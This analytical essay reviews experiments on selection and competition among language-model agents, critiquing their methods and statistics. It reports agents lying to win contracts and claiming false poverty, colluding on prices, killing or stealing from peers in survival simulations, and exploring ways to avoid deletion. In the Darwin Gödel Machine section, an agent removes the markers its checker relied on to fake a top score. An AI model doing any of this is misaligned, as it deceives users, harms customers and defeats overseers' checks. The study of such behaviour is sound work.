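An earlier paper by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), tested whether agents become more cooperative when the richest half survives. In its game, 12 agents start with 10 units each and meet in changing pairs for 12 rounds. In each pair, one agent decides how much to give, and the other receives twice that amount. If everyone always gave everything, the average agent would finish with 30,720 units. But an agent immediately loses whatever it gives and benefits only if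 others are generous to it later.

A donor can see what its partner gave in the previous round, and what the partner's earlier partner gave, going back up to three rounds. It can therefore give less to agents that gave little. After the game, the six richest agents stay. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, modify them and join the next game. The experiment ran five times with each of three models, for ten generations each time.

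Only the populations running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more cooperative on average. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash showed no reliable improvement, and populations running on OpenAI's GPT-4o gave less over time. In sample strategies, Claude's opening gift rose from 40 per cent of its resources in the first generation to 62 per cent in the tenth, while GPT-4o's fell from 20 to 6 per cent.

Runs of the same model also differed, and two of Claude's five runs failed to develop cooperation. First-generation agents gave 44 and 47 per cent on average in those two runs, compared with 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three that succeeded. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation may collapse if initial giving is below some threshold, but five runs are too few to establish one.

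In another version, agents could spend their own units to take away twice as many from a partner. Claude's populations became richer, although they punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini's populations punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters and became much poorer.

The experiment had no neutral control, so it's hard to tell how much of any trend came from selection. Suppose survivors and removed agents both give 50 per cent, and each new agent gives 55 per cent because the model tends to make strategies more generous when it modifies them. Half the population is new, so the average rises to 52.5 per cent in one generation even though selection had no effect. In the Price equation, the entire rise is in the second term.

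Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. The results also give some evidence of selection. In six generations of Claude's best run, the surviving agents were more generous than the removed ones by a growing margin, but this happened in only two generations of GPT-4o's best run. A control that kept six agents at random and passed on their strategies would help separate the two effects.

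The prompts also told the agents that their goal was to maximise their units and that the best-performing half would survive. The agents may therefore have chosen their strategies with selection in mind, which agents in the arithmetic market couldn't do.

### Newer tests of cooperation

Later work does no rewriting during the selection stage. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026), four newer models wrote strategies with aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitudes for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A simulation then had 12 agents with these attitudes compete until only one attitude remained, and repeated this 500 times for each condition.

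If success had no influence on which agents were copied, each of the three attitudes would take over in one run in three, because each started with four agents. Aggressive agents took over in only 2 to 27 per cent of runs, depending on the model and the prompt, so selection worked against them.

The advantage mostly disappeared in harsher conditions. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and one move in ten was randomly reversed, aggressive agents took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs. The average across the models and prompts was about 65 per cent, close to the 67 per cent expected without selection. The highest figure, 77 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, was only ten points above that expected rate.

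OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, while GPT-4o had been the least cooperative in the giving game. Zúñiga Bolívar takes this as a sign that a model's generation matters as well as its maker, although the two games also differ.

Cooperation is harder to maintain in large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. Users compared results with random peers and tended to copy the choices of those who had earned more. Unpopular combinations of model and instruction disappeared without an operator disconnecting any agents.

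In one of the games, each agent can keep 1 unit or contribute it, and the game doubles all contributions and divides them equally. A contributor gets back half of its own unit in a group of four, but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. Agents also saw only how many others had contributed, so they couldn't withhold help from a particular free-rider. In the larger groups, the populations became mostly selfish and earned little in total. In the giving game, cooperation also became weaker among Claude's agents and disappeared among Gemini's when donors could see only one previous round.

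### Coding agents that rewrite their own code

Selecting agents by performance can also improve how they use a model. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The system starts with one coding agent, made of ordinary code around a fixed language model. In each of 80 steps, the system chooses a parent agent, which reads the logs of its tests, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks.

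Agents with higher scores are more likely to become parents, but the system gives some preference to those with few offspring. It discards only agents that don't run or can no longer edit code. The others stay in an archive, and even the worst has some chance of becoming a parent. Archived agents don't need to keep running, so storing a poor one takes few resources.

On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks, up from 20 per cent for the original. Two agents in its lineage, at steps 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, much like the harmful mutations that later proved necessary in Avida.

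Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without the archive, which always modified the most recent working agent, whatever its score. This version did worse than the full system. It is close to a neutral control, though it follows one line of agents instead of a population. A version in which the original agent made all the changes did worse too, which suggests that the agents had also become better at improving code.

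On a second benchmark, Polyglot, the original agent solved 14.0 per cent of the 50 tasks used for selection, and the best agent solved 38.0 per cent. On the full benchmark, the original scored 14.2 per cent, but the best agent dropped to 30.7 per cent. Some of its lead on the smaller set was probably due to luck or to changes that suited those particular tasks. It still solved more than twice as many tasks as the original on the full benchmark.

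The improvements also carried over to other tasks and to another model. The best agent from SWE-bench solved 28.9 per cent of the Polyglot tasks, which had not been used to select it. When the researchers replaced its model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0 per cent for the original agent with the same new model.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues instead selected agents that produced fewer fake tool results. The underlying model sometimes generated output for a tool, such as a software test, that it had not run. The researchers placed markers in the records of real tool use and searched the model's text for imitations of those markers. Agents with fewer fake results scored higher, up to a maximum of 2.

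One agent reached the maximum score after only two modifications to its line, but it hadn't solved the problem. It had removed the markers that the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave them alone. Another agent made real progress but scored lower, at 1.67. An operator who kept only the top scorer would have disconnected the agent that worked better.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the agents could see the code. Hiding the code didn't eliminate the cheating, because the agents could still edit the records that the check relied on. The researchers could trace what had happened because they had kept every agent's changes.

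Later systems have changed what such a search selects for. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by the performance of its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. This could protect an agent that scores poorly but has promising descendants, although a clade's score is only as reliable as the tests behind it.

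## Language-model agents optimised to beat competitors

An operator can use competition to shape agents without disconnecting any of them, by changing each agent according to what wins, which is learning rather than selection of a population. An agent that loses one contest can try something new in the next, whereas removing and copying agents can only spread behaviour that some agent already shows. The agent may also know that it is competing and plan to win, which the agents in the arithmetic market with bankruptcies couldn't do.

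### Bidding for contracts

In *Evolving Deception*, Zonghao Ying and colleagues test six models in 50 fictional bidding contests for contracts. In each contest, a client describes what it needs, and each of two bidders receives a private profile of its real skills, costs and delivery times. OpenAI's GPT-4o plays both the client, which reads only what the bidders write, and an auditor, which compares each statement with the bidder's profile and counts the false claims.

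A bidder learns by rewriting its own instructions. After a session of five rounds, it reads the record, works out why it won or lost, and writes a new strategy. Ying and colleagues allowed only one rewrite. These are the results when the prompts neither permitted nor forbade deception:

| Model | Contests won, before and after | Contests with a false claim | False claims per contest |
|---|---|---|---|
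| GPT-5 | 6% to 48% | 94% to 98% | 3.5 to 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% to 36% | 90% to 96% | 3.1 to 3.5 |
| Grok 4 | 10% to 40% | 86% to 90% | 3.3 to 3.6 |
| Qwen3 Max | 8% to 44% | 88% to 94% | 3.6 to 3.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 2% to 32% | 88% to 92% | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% to 20% | 84% to 92% | 3.0 to 3.4 |

Ying and colleagues conclude that competition makes agents drift towards deception. The drift is small, however, because the agents were already lying in nearly nine out of ten contests. On average, wins rose more than sixfold while false claims rose by about a tenth, so the agents must also have improved in other ways or become better at choosing their lies.

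The wins are also hard to interpret. Before the rewrite, the bidder and its rival together won only about 8 per cent of contests, so the client must have rejected both in the rest, although it had instructions to name a winner. The rival had so few contracts to lose that most of the improvement must have come from contests that previously had no winner. The rivals also lied roughly as often as the bidder, so the test didn't show how liars fare against honest bidders.

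In a smaller test with ten scenarios and three models, the researchers varied the advice that agents received before rewriting their instructions. One group received only neutral advice to analyse the result and improve. A second was told not to lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation, and a third was told that ethics were secondary to victory. The prompts for all three groups still allowed agents to misrepresent themselves.

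Gemini won every contest after the advice to be honest, and Kimi won 90 per cent after the advice to deceive. Gemini's result doesn't show that honesty can win, because Gemini still made false claims after the honest advice. False claims appeared in about 40 per cent of turns after that advice, compared with as many as 82 per cent under neutral advice, but Gemini and Kimi made more of them per contest, more than five compared with fewer than four. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires. But they define this measure as a count of lies, so the agents seem to have told more lies in fewer turns.

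Deceptive strategies also carried over better to new contests. When they used strategies from one scenario in nine others, Gemini and Qwen won all nine after the advice to deceive, while Qwen won 67 per cent after the advice to be honest. The agents usually recognised their own deception. Under neutral advice, they later identified every deception the auditor had found, though some called it bluffing or said they had been following instructions.

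An honest bidder may have had little chance in this arena. In the sample scenario, a client wants a website for at most $5,000 within 14 days. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. To be honest, either bidder would have to admit that it can't meet a strict requirement. Neither ever has to deliver the website, whereas a real contractor who promises 14 days and takes 21 may lose the payment or the next contract.

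Using a model as judge is a smaller concern, because two people who reviewed 50 sessions agreed with GPT-4o's choice of winner 96 per cent of the time. Their counts of false claims also correlated with the auditor's at 0.89.

### Training on an audience's approval

Competition can change a model's weights as well as its prompt. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts. They gave the models real product descriptions, candidate biographies and news articles to work from, and instructed them to stay faithful to these sources.

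El and Zou compared two training methods. For each source, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people played by GPT-4o-mini each chose the one they preferred. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the message that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discards the others. This resembles selection among agents, except that it selects among one agent's messages. Text feedback adds training to predict what each member of the audience thought of the messages.

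On average, text feedback produced slightly more wins, and the two methods had similar effects on harmful content. The results for text feedback were:

| Setting | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Messages with harmful content, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
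| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Invented figures: 5.7% to 7.2%; populist language: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Invented figures: 5.1% to 6.4%; populist language: 23.0% to 25.0% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Invented figures: 1.7% to 4.8%; encouragement of unsafe acts: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Invented figures: 7.8% to 5.5%; encouragement of unsafe acts: 1.0% to 1.4% |

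El and Zou count any number that doesn't appear in the source as disinformation. One post said a bombing had killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. In the sales test, a trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention silicone.

The paper's best-known figures make the trade-off between success and honesty look worse than its table does. The 188.6 per cent rise in social media disinformation means that about three more posts in every hundred contained it. The abstract also pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes with a 22.3 per cent rise in election disinformation, but the gain comes from Llama trained with text feedback and the rise from Qwen trained with rejection fine-tuning. After training, Llama's social media posts contained fewer invented figures, while Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading and won almost no extra sales.

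False content can explain only a small part of the extra wins. If Qwen's three extra posts per hundred with invented figures had all won their contests, instead of having an even chance, they would have added about 1.6 points to its win rate, which rose by 7.5. For Llama's sales pitches, the same calculation gives less than 0.2 points out of 5.9. Unless the checks missed most of the false content, the extra wins came mainly from other changes, such as style or emphasis. In that case, the harm looks like a correlated response, and a company could probably discard misleading messages before training without losing many sales.

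El and Zou compared their two training methods with each other and with the untrained models, but not with a neutral control, such as a model trained on randomly chosen messages. Training a model on its own messages may change how often it invents figures even if the audience has no influence on which messages are chosen. A run with random choices would show how much of the change comes from the audience.

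The size of the harm also depends on the audience. El and Zou first used an audience described by short biographies, then repeated the tests with one described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often, and misrepresentation and populist language rose by nearly a fifth on average. But election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

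The gain in sales carried over to people. El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions, one by the trained Llama and one by the untrained Llama, and the participants preferred the trained model's description in 56.2 per cent of 925 choices. The statistical test treats these choices as independent, but they came from only 49 pairs of descriptions, each judged by 19 people, so the result is less certain than it appears. The participants also didn't buy anything, so they had no chance to find out whether a description was false.

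### Bargaining for a better price

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, measured the harm to the other side in money. In their simulated negotiations, a buyer and a seller exchange messages and offers. The buyer has a maximum price and the seller a minimum, such as $2 and $1 for rice, and any price between the two leaves both better off. GPT-5.2 is given both limits and rates honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness. A score of 2 means that the agent withholds information but doesn't lie.

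In the first test, before any training, agents that knew both sides' limits while their partner knew only its own scored between 1.0 and 1.3 on all five models. Their misleading claims didn't help them. The less informed side got the better price, apparently because it opened with more ambitious demands.

The researchers then trained another model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward was the agent's share of the gain from trade. Training the buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45 per cent of the gap between the buyer's and seller's limits and lowered its honesty score by 0.35. Training the seller moved the price by 35 or 47 per cent, depending on the training method, and lowered honesty by up to 0.72. In the second case, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money on average.

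When the same model learned both roles by bargaining with itself, it learned to demand more in each role and closed fewer deals. Because a failed deal leaves both sides with nothing, the combined gain of buyer and seller fell by as much as 14 per cent of the amount available.

The honesty scores may partly reflect these demands. In a sample negotiation, the trained and untrained agents wrote nearly the same bland messages, but the trained agent made much more aggressive offers. A judge who knows the seller's real limit could consider a high offer dishonest even if the message contains no false statement. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained only one small model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. No agent remembered earlier negotiations, so the agents had less to lose from a bad reputation than a seller that meets the same customers every week.

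### Sellers that profit together

Two agents can also both raise their profits at the customers' expense. Suppose they sell the same product to a total of 100 customers a month, and each unit costs $4 to supply. If both charge $6, each sells 50 units and earns $100. If both charge $9 and still sell 50 units each, each earns $250 and the customers pay $300 more in total.

Either agent could charge $8 and take every customer, which would earn it $400 that month. But if its rival responds and both return to $6, the first agent earns only $1,500 over the year, instead of the $3,000 it would have earned by staying at $9. Agents that learn from their own yearly profit therefore have a reason to keep prices high without ever communicating, which economists call tacit collusion.

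Whether selection encourages price cuts or collusion depends on the metric. The agent that cuts its price earns less over the year than it could have, but still earns more than its rival, which makes $1,100. An operator that kept only the higher earner would encourage price cuts, because competition by rank rewards an agent for harming its rival, though here that harm benefits customers. An operator that kept any agent earning more than $2,000 would instead encourage collusion.

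Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tested how prompts change when a program optimises them for profit. Two agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 each set the price of one product for 30 periods. Each saw its own costs, sales and profits, but only its rival's price. After each of three rounds of four simulated markets, another GPT-5.2 agent read the records and rewrote the guidance that both sellers shared.

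Tian compared the results with the competitive equilibrium, in which neither seller can earn more by changing its price alone, and with the monopoly price, which a single company selling both products would choose. The agents charged more than the competitive price before any optimisation, and the new guidance didn't significantly raise their total profit. But their prices became steadier, and each agent's profit moved closer to its share under the monopoly price. The agents behaved similarly in four new markets.

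The guidance for the sellers was to "ratchet" their prices upwards when the competitor's prices rose, keep a steady discount to that competitor, and stop testing new prices after a couple of weak results. It included no instruction to collude, and each piece of advice could help an individual seller, but two sellers that follow it will tend to raise prices together and avoid undercutting each other.

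The evidence for improved coordination is fairly weak. Only the last round differed significantly from the start (p = 0.03), and Tian made several comparisons, apparently without correcting for this. The optimiser was also instructed to maximise the sellers' combined profit, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if each seller's owner optimised a separate prompt. It is closer to the case of one software supplier serving two competitors and using both their records to improve its product.

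Other results suggest that agents also collude without shared guidance, but that small changes can prevent it. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier tests in which agents charged more than the competitive price under two prompts, neither of which mentioned collusion. The agents charged more when the prompt emphasised long-run profit than when it mentioned that lower prices can increase sales.

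*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that collusion weakened when the competing agents differed from each other. A simple instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices almost to the cost of production, which is below the competitive equilibrium. An operator that fills a market with copies of its most profitable seller may therefore make collusion easier by removing the differences between agents.

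### The cost of staying honest

Training for a company's benefit doesn't always make a model lie more. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents. The researchers first checked that each model knew the customer was entitled to something, such as a refund, so that they wouldn't count a mistake as a lie. They then gave the model a business reason to refuse it, without telling the model to deceive anyone.

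Some models rarely made false claims under this pressure, while others did so in several kinds of business. In a separate training experiment, no reward that favoured the company raised the rate of lying by more than chance could explain, and rewards for honesty lowered it. Unlike the audiences in *Moloch's Bargain*, the customers in these tests could look up the company's policy and challenge the agent. Customers who trusted the agent less were more likely to do so.

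An operator can also include honesty in the metric. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on conversations about housing, rewarding task success and penalising deception. Deception fell by 77.6 per cent compared with the standard model, without a significant loss in performance.

In *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025), a sales agent talked to a simulated buyer for three rounds about a product with known flaws. The agent sold less when the researchers steered it towards honesty. Steering still produced better sales than prompting at the same level of honesty, so the loss in sales depends partly on how an operator makes its agents honest.

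The cost also depends on whether the metric includes what happens after the sale. Suppose each sale earns $10 in profit and a false claim raises sales from 50 to 56 per hundred visitors, bringing in an extra $60. If a buyer discovers the lie and returns the product, the company loses the $10 profit and spends another $10 handling the return. The claim then loses money if more than about 5 per cent of the 56 buyers return the product. An agent trained only on the number of sales would still learn to make the claim.

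## Agents that must earn or score enough to keep running

The agents in the arithmetic market couldn't see their balances and didn't know they could go bankrupt. In other experiments, agents see how much energy or money they have left and know they stop when it runs out. They can then act to stay online, perhaps by abandoning their task or taking energy or money from other agents.

### Agents that can kill for energy

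Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid with scattered energy sources. An agent uses 1 unit of energy per step if it stays still and 2 if it moves, and it gains 50 from an energy source. It can also give energy to a neighbour, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to create a new agent. The prompt lists these actions and includes a warning that an agent dies if its energy falls below zero, but it contains no instruction to survive.

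In the harshest test, two neighbouring agents started with 20 units of energy each, and the grid contained no more. An agent that stayed still would last about 20 steps, or about 40 if it immediately killed the other. The researchers repeated the test with one sentence added to the prompt, describing the agent as a player in a simulation game.

In another test, researchers told a single agent to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. A poison area lay across the route, and the prompt included a warning that stepping on it would soon kill the agent.

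| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when the prompt mentioned a game | Obeyed the order to cross the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

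When the route was safe, every model obeyed in all its trials except GPT-4o mini, which obeyed in half.

Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but all the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials under the standard prompt and in one when the prompt mentioned a game. Even if the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 8 per cent of the time. A model that attacks in a third of such situations would have about a 9 per cent chance of not attacking in any of six trials.

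GPT-4o attacked less when an extra sentence in the prompt called the situation a game. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that this is because its usual aggression reflects a genuine survival instinct. But the model may also be continuing both prompts as stories, with the extra sentence changing the kind of story.

Agents that turned back in the poison test may have concluded that the task was impossible, rather than valued survival above it. Agents travelled about 14 squares north on the safe route, but even the models that always obeyed averaged fewer than seven when there was poison, so they seem to have died before reaching the treasure. To test whether agents value survival above the task, the researchers could let the poison kill an agent only after it had collected the treasure.

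In a separate run with plentiful energy, GPT-4o mini agents multiplied rapidly over 200 steps, although nobody had told them to. All of them used the same model and system prompt, so there was little inherited variation for selection to act on. The experiment mainly shows how existing models behave when energy is scarce, not how a population would change over many rounds of removal and copying.

### Ten agents in a simulated town

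Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at Emergence AI, which builds AI systems for businesses, ran a longer and more complicated test in *Emergence World*. They placed ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. The town had a town hall and a library, and the agents had more than 120 tools for actions such as voting, writing blogs and setting fire to buildings.

Each agent's energy falls constantly, and its prompt includes the warning "YOU WILL DIE" if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Every agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its recent achievements to the others, who vote on which agent deserves a grant. It can also ask for credits as a gift or steal up to ten at a time. The town's rules forbid theft, violence and arson, but the software allows them.

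The researchers ran five versions of the town, four with a single model each and one with a mixture of all four. The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's shorter account. The last column, from the paper, counts cases in which an agent falsely claimed to be out of credits.

| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed false claims of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
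| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 3 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | 0 |

Keeping only the single-model towns whose agents were still running at the end would not separate peaceful towns from violent ones. An operator who did this would keep Claude's town, which had no crimes, and Gemini's, which had 683, but lose Grok's violent town and GPT-5 mini's peaceful one. The Gemini and Grok towns each had about 46 crimes a day, yet all of Gemini's agents survived and all of Grok's died.

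An agent's survival is therefore little evidence of good conduct here, because the rule removes agents that run out of energy, whatever else they do. It would remove thieves only if theft made them lose energy or credits, for example because other agents refused them grants. Otherwise, theft can help an agent survive by bringing in credits. An operator that wants survival to depend on good conduct has to penalize bad conduct, as Pilgrim and colleagues did when they fined agents for wrong answers.

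The GPT-5 mini agents died because they failed to take the actions they needed to survive, according to Emergence AI. They also cast no votes on town hall proposals. If they didn't vote on grants either, they would have cut off one another's main source of credits, and each agent could have starved without doing anything wrong.

Deaths could only shrink a population, because no new agents replaced the dead. Agents could vote to create a new one, and the mixed town did, but the new agent never appeared. The experiment therefore had differential survival without copying, which Price called subset selection.

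### Lies about running out of credits

Claude's agents committed no crimes, but they told the most confirmed lies about their need for credits. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent it one, when the town's records showed that it still had credits to spend. The crime count leaves out these lies because it includes only punches, thefts and arson.

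Akkil and colleagues found these cases by having a language model read every action, then checking the ones it flagged against the records. The check was needed because the model had often flagged true accusations of theft or arson as lies. The remaining counts still exaggerate the differences between towns, because a false plea sent to five agents counts five times and Claude's town ran nearly four times as long as Grok's. Per day, Claude's agents made about 1.2 confirmed false pleas and Grok's about one.

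An operator faces the same problem if it lets agents ask for more time or computing power when they are close to disconnection. An agent that exaggerates its need gets resources that would otherwise go to agents that report honestly. The operator can prevent this particular lie by checking each agent's balance directly instead of asking the agent.

### What the town can and can't show

The agents' instructions may explain much of the violence. Each agent had to maintain its "influence" as well as its energy, and the prompt listed punching and intimidation among the ways to restore influence, while warning that violence was criminal. The conflict mediator's prompt told that agent to create conflict and suggested physical confrontations. But every town used the same prompts, so they can't explain why Claude's agents never attacked anyone.

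Emergence AI says that Claude agents, which were peaceful on their own, adopted coercive tactics in the mixed town, and that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers. The evidence is three actions out of 8,168. One Claude agent threatened a Gemini agent and stole from it twice, after the Gemini agent had twice burned down the Claude agent's home. This looks at least as much like retaliation as a newly learned norm.

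Grok's agents changed much more, and for the better. In their own town, 4.6 per cent of their actions broke the rules, compared with 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that calmer neighbours restrained them. They also suggest that the mixed town as a whole may have developed some restraint, because its crime count rose quickly and then levelled off. But according to the company, the count levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, leaving fewer to commit crimes. The paper also attributes only 237 violations to agents in the mixed town, compared with the company's figure of 352.

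The main weakness is that the researchers give detailed figures for only one town per version. They ran each version several times and report that the general pattern stayed the same, but readers can't tell how much the figures varied between runs. Each town counts as one observation rather than ten, because its ten agents react to one another and a single early theft can start a feud that accounts for hundreds of later crimes.

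Akkil and colleagues accept that one run can't support a ranking of the models, and they used cheaper models instead of each developer's best. In its own account, the company goes further and argues that autonomous AI needs formally verified safety architectures, meaning software whose limits engineers can prove mathematically. A company that sells AI systems may benefit if customers believe that ordinary agents are hard to control, so an independent group should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on its results.

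### The second simulation

Emergence AI released the results of a second simulation in September 2026. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* describes eight towns of ten agents each, which ran for 16 days. Seven towns each used a single model, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, and the eighth used a mix of models.

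Grok's town again died out on the fourth day. According to the Bulgarian news report *Нова притеснителна симулация*, the town's agents ran out of energy after failing to cooperate, while every other town lasted more than two weeks. The GPT-5.5 town survived far longer than the earlier GPT-5 mini town, so the GPT-5 mini deaths don't seem typical of all OpenAI's models.

This time the researchers also introduced sudden threats, including a false claim that human lawmakers were about to shut the town down. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that agents that believed humans might end the experiment explored ways to survive deletion. In another scenario, agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" one of their peers. That vote shows how agents acting as judges can remove a good performer if they don't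 verify what they hear.

The agents also developed jargon that outsiders found hard to follow. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты»* reports that other language models judged 40 per cent of messages unintelligible in Gemini's town, 35 per cent in OpenAI's and 30 per cent in Claude's. The figures don't measure how many messages people failed to understand.

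Satya Nitta, a co-founder of the company, told reporters there was clear evidence that the agents were trying to be less transparent. But according to The Insider, the full report notes that shared jargon isn't in itself a sign of deliberate concealment. Human professions develop jargon too, often to save time. Jargon would still make work harder for an operator who checks the agents' scores by reading their messages.

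### Spore.fun

In live systems, the money that keeps an agent running can come from real people. Spore.fun is a network of agents that pay for their own computing by issuing cryptocurrency. Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network, which supplies the computing, launched it in December 2024. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) read the original agent's posts on X, traced the agents' transactions and interviewed Spore.fun's developers.

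Each new agent issues its own cryptocurrency token, promotes it on X, and uses the money it raises to pay for computing. If the total market value of its tokens reaches $500,000, the agent can create offspring, which receive copies of its settings with random changes, for instance to how often they post. An agent that doesn't reach the threshold within a set period, such as 14 days, must shut itself down, and any money it has left goes into a common fund.

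The original agent had two offspring, named Adam and Eve. The next three generations had six, four and one agents. By May 2025, only the original was still running. Its tokens had a market value of $1.1 million and its wallet held about $114,000. At least one agent in each of the second, third and fourth generations must have reached $500,000 to have offspring, so some agents stopped running even after passing the test.

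Market value is a poor measure of what an agent has earned, because it is just the latest price multiplied by the number of tokens. If someone buys 1,000 out of a billion tokens for a total of 50 cents, the market value is $500,000, although only 50 cents has been spent. Real trading in these tokens involved much more money, but it came from people who hoped the price would rise. The income that Hu and Rong describe didn't come from customers who paid an agent for useful work.

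Speculators put large sums into Adam's and Eve's tokens almost as soon as they went on sale, before either agent had much chance to show what it could do. Hu and Rong conclude that public attention can affect an agent's early prospects more than the rules in its code. If buyers choose a token because the agent's parent was famous, selection can favour a family of agents without improving their performance.

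The developers also made some of the adaptations themselves. Automated traders known as snipers wiped out one generation of agents by buying up new tokens the moment they appeared, which left little for ordinary buyers. The developers responded with a patch that spread each launch over seven possible tokens, and later had agents start several launches and abandon any with suspicious buying. Hu and Rong call this a co-evolutionary arms race, but it isn't evidence that selection among agents produced the new defences, because people wrote them.

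Spore.fun's agents were much less independent than suggested by its motto that only AI may create AI. They run on protected hardware that prevents even the hardware's owner from interfering, but their developers kept a switch that could stop any agent, and X could suspend an agent's account and cut it off from its buyers.

Hu and Rong also see self-determination in a disagreement between Adam and Eve, two agents with identical code. When a developer proposed adding ideas from the public to their offspring, Adam rejected the plan and Eve welcomed it. They may have disagreed because they had accumulated different memories on X, or by chance, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Researchers would have to ask many copies of each agent to tell whether the memories made a difference.

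Tong then acted on a language model's remark by setting different selection rules for the two families. Adam's descendants would have no protection against snipers, so many would die and a few might succeed spectacularly. A fixed threshold already encourages this kind of gamble.

### Stopping at a zero balance

Conway Research's Automaton, another project for agents that pay their own running costs, has a simpler rule and stops an agent when its balance reaches zero. Unlike Spore.fun's threshold, this rule doesn't require an agent to become popular, but it doesn't show whether the agent earns enough to cover its costs.

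Suppose an agent costs $5 a day to run and its owner gives it $100. If it earns nothing, it lasts 20 days. If it earns $4 a day from customers, it lasts 100 days while losing $1 a day. If the owner adds $1 a day, it can run indefinitely. Someone who sees only that the agent is still online can't tell whether its earnings cover its costs or its owner is making up the difference. A public record that separated payments for work from deposits, gifts and token sales would make claims about self-supporting agents much easier to check.

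### Agents that don't put survival first

Some of the behaviour in these experiments is hard to explain by a general drive to survive. In the grid world, Gemini 2.5 Pro killed its neighbour in half of the scarcity trials, but walked into the poison every time the task required it. GPT-4.1 mini never attacked, but usually avoided the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave energy away in 83 per cent of the scarcity trials, even though it was close to running out itself. If each model had a single drive to stay alive, its behaviour should be more consistent between tests.

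Masumori and Ikegami nevertheless conclude that all eight models showed survival-oriented behaviour. They count self-preservation, reproduction and helping the group as forms of it. This definition is so broad that both killing and feeding a neighbour support the conclusion, and it isn't clear what result would have counted against it.

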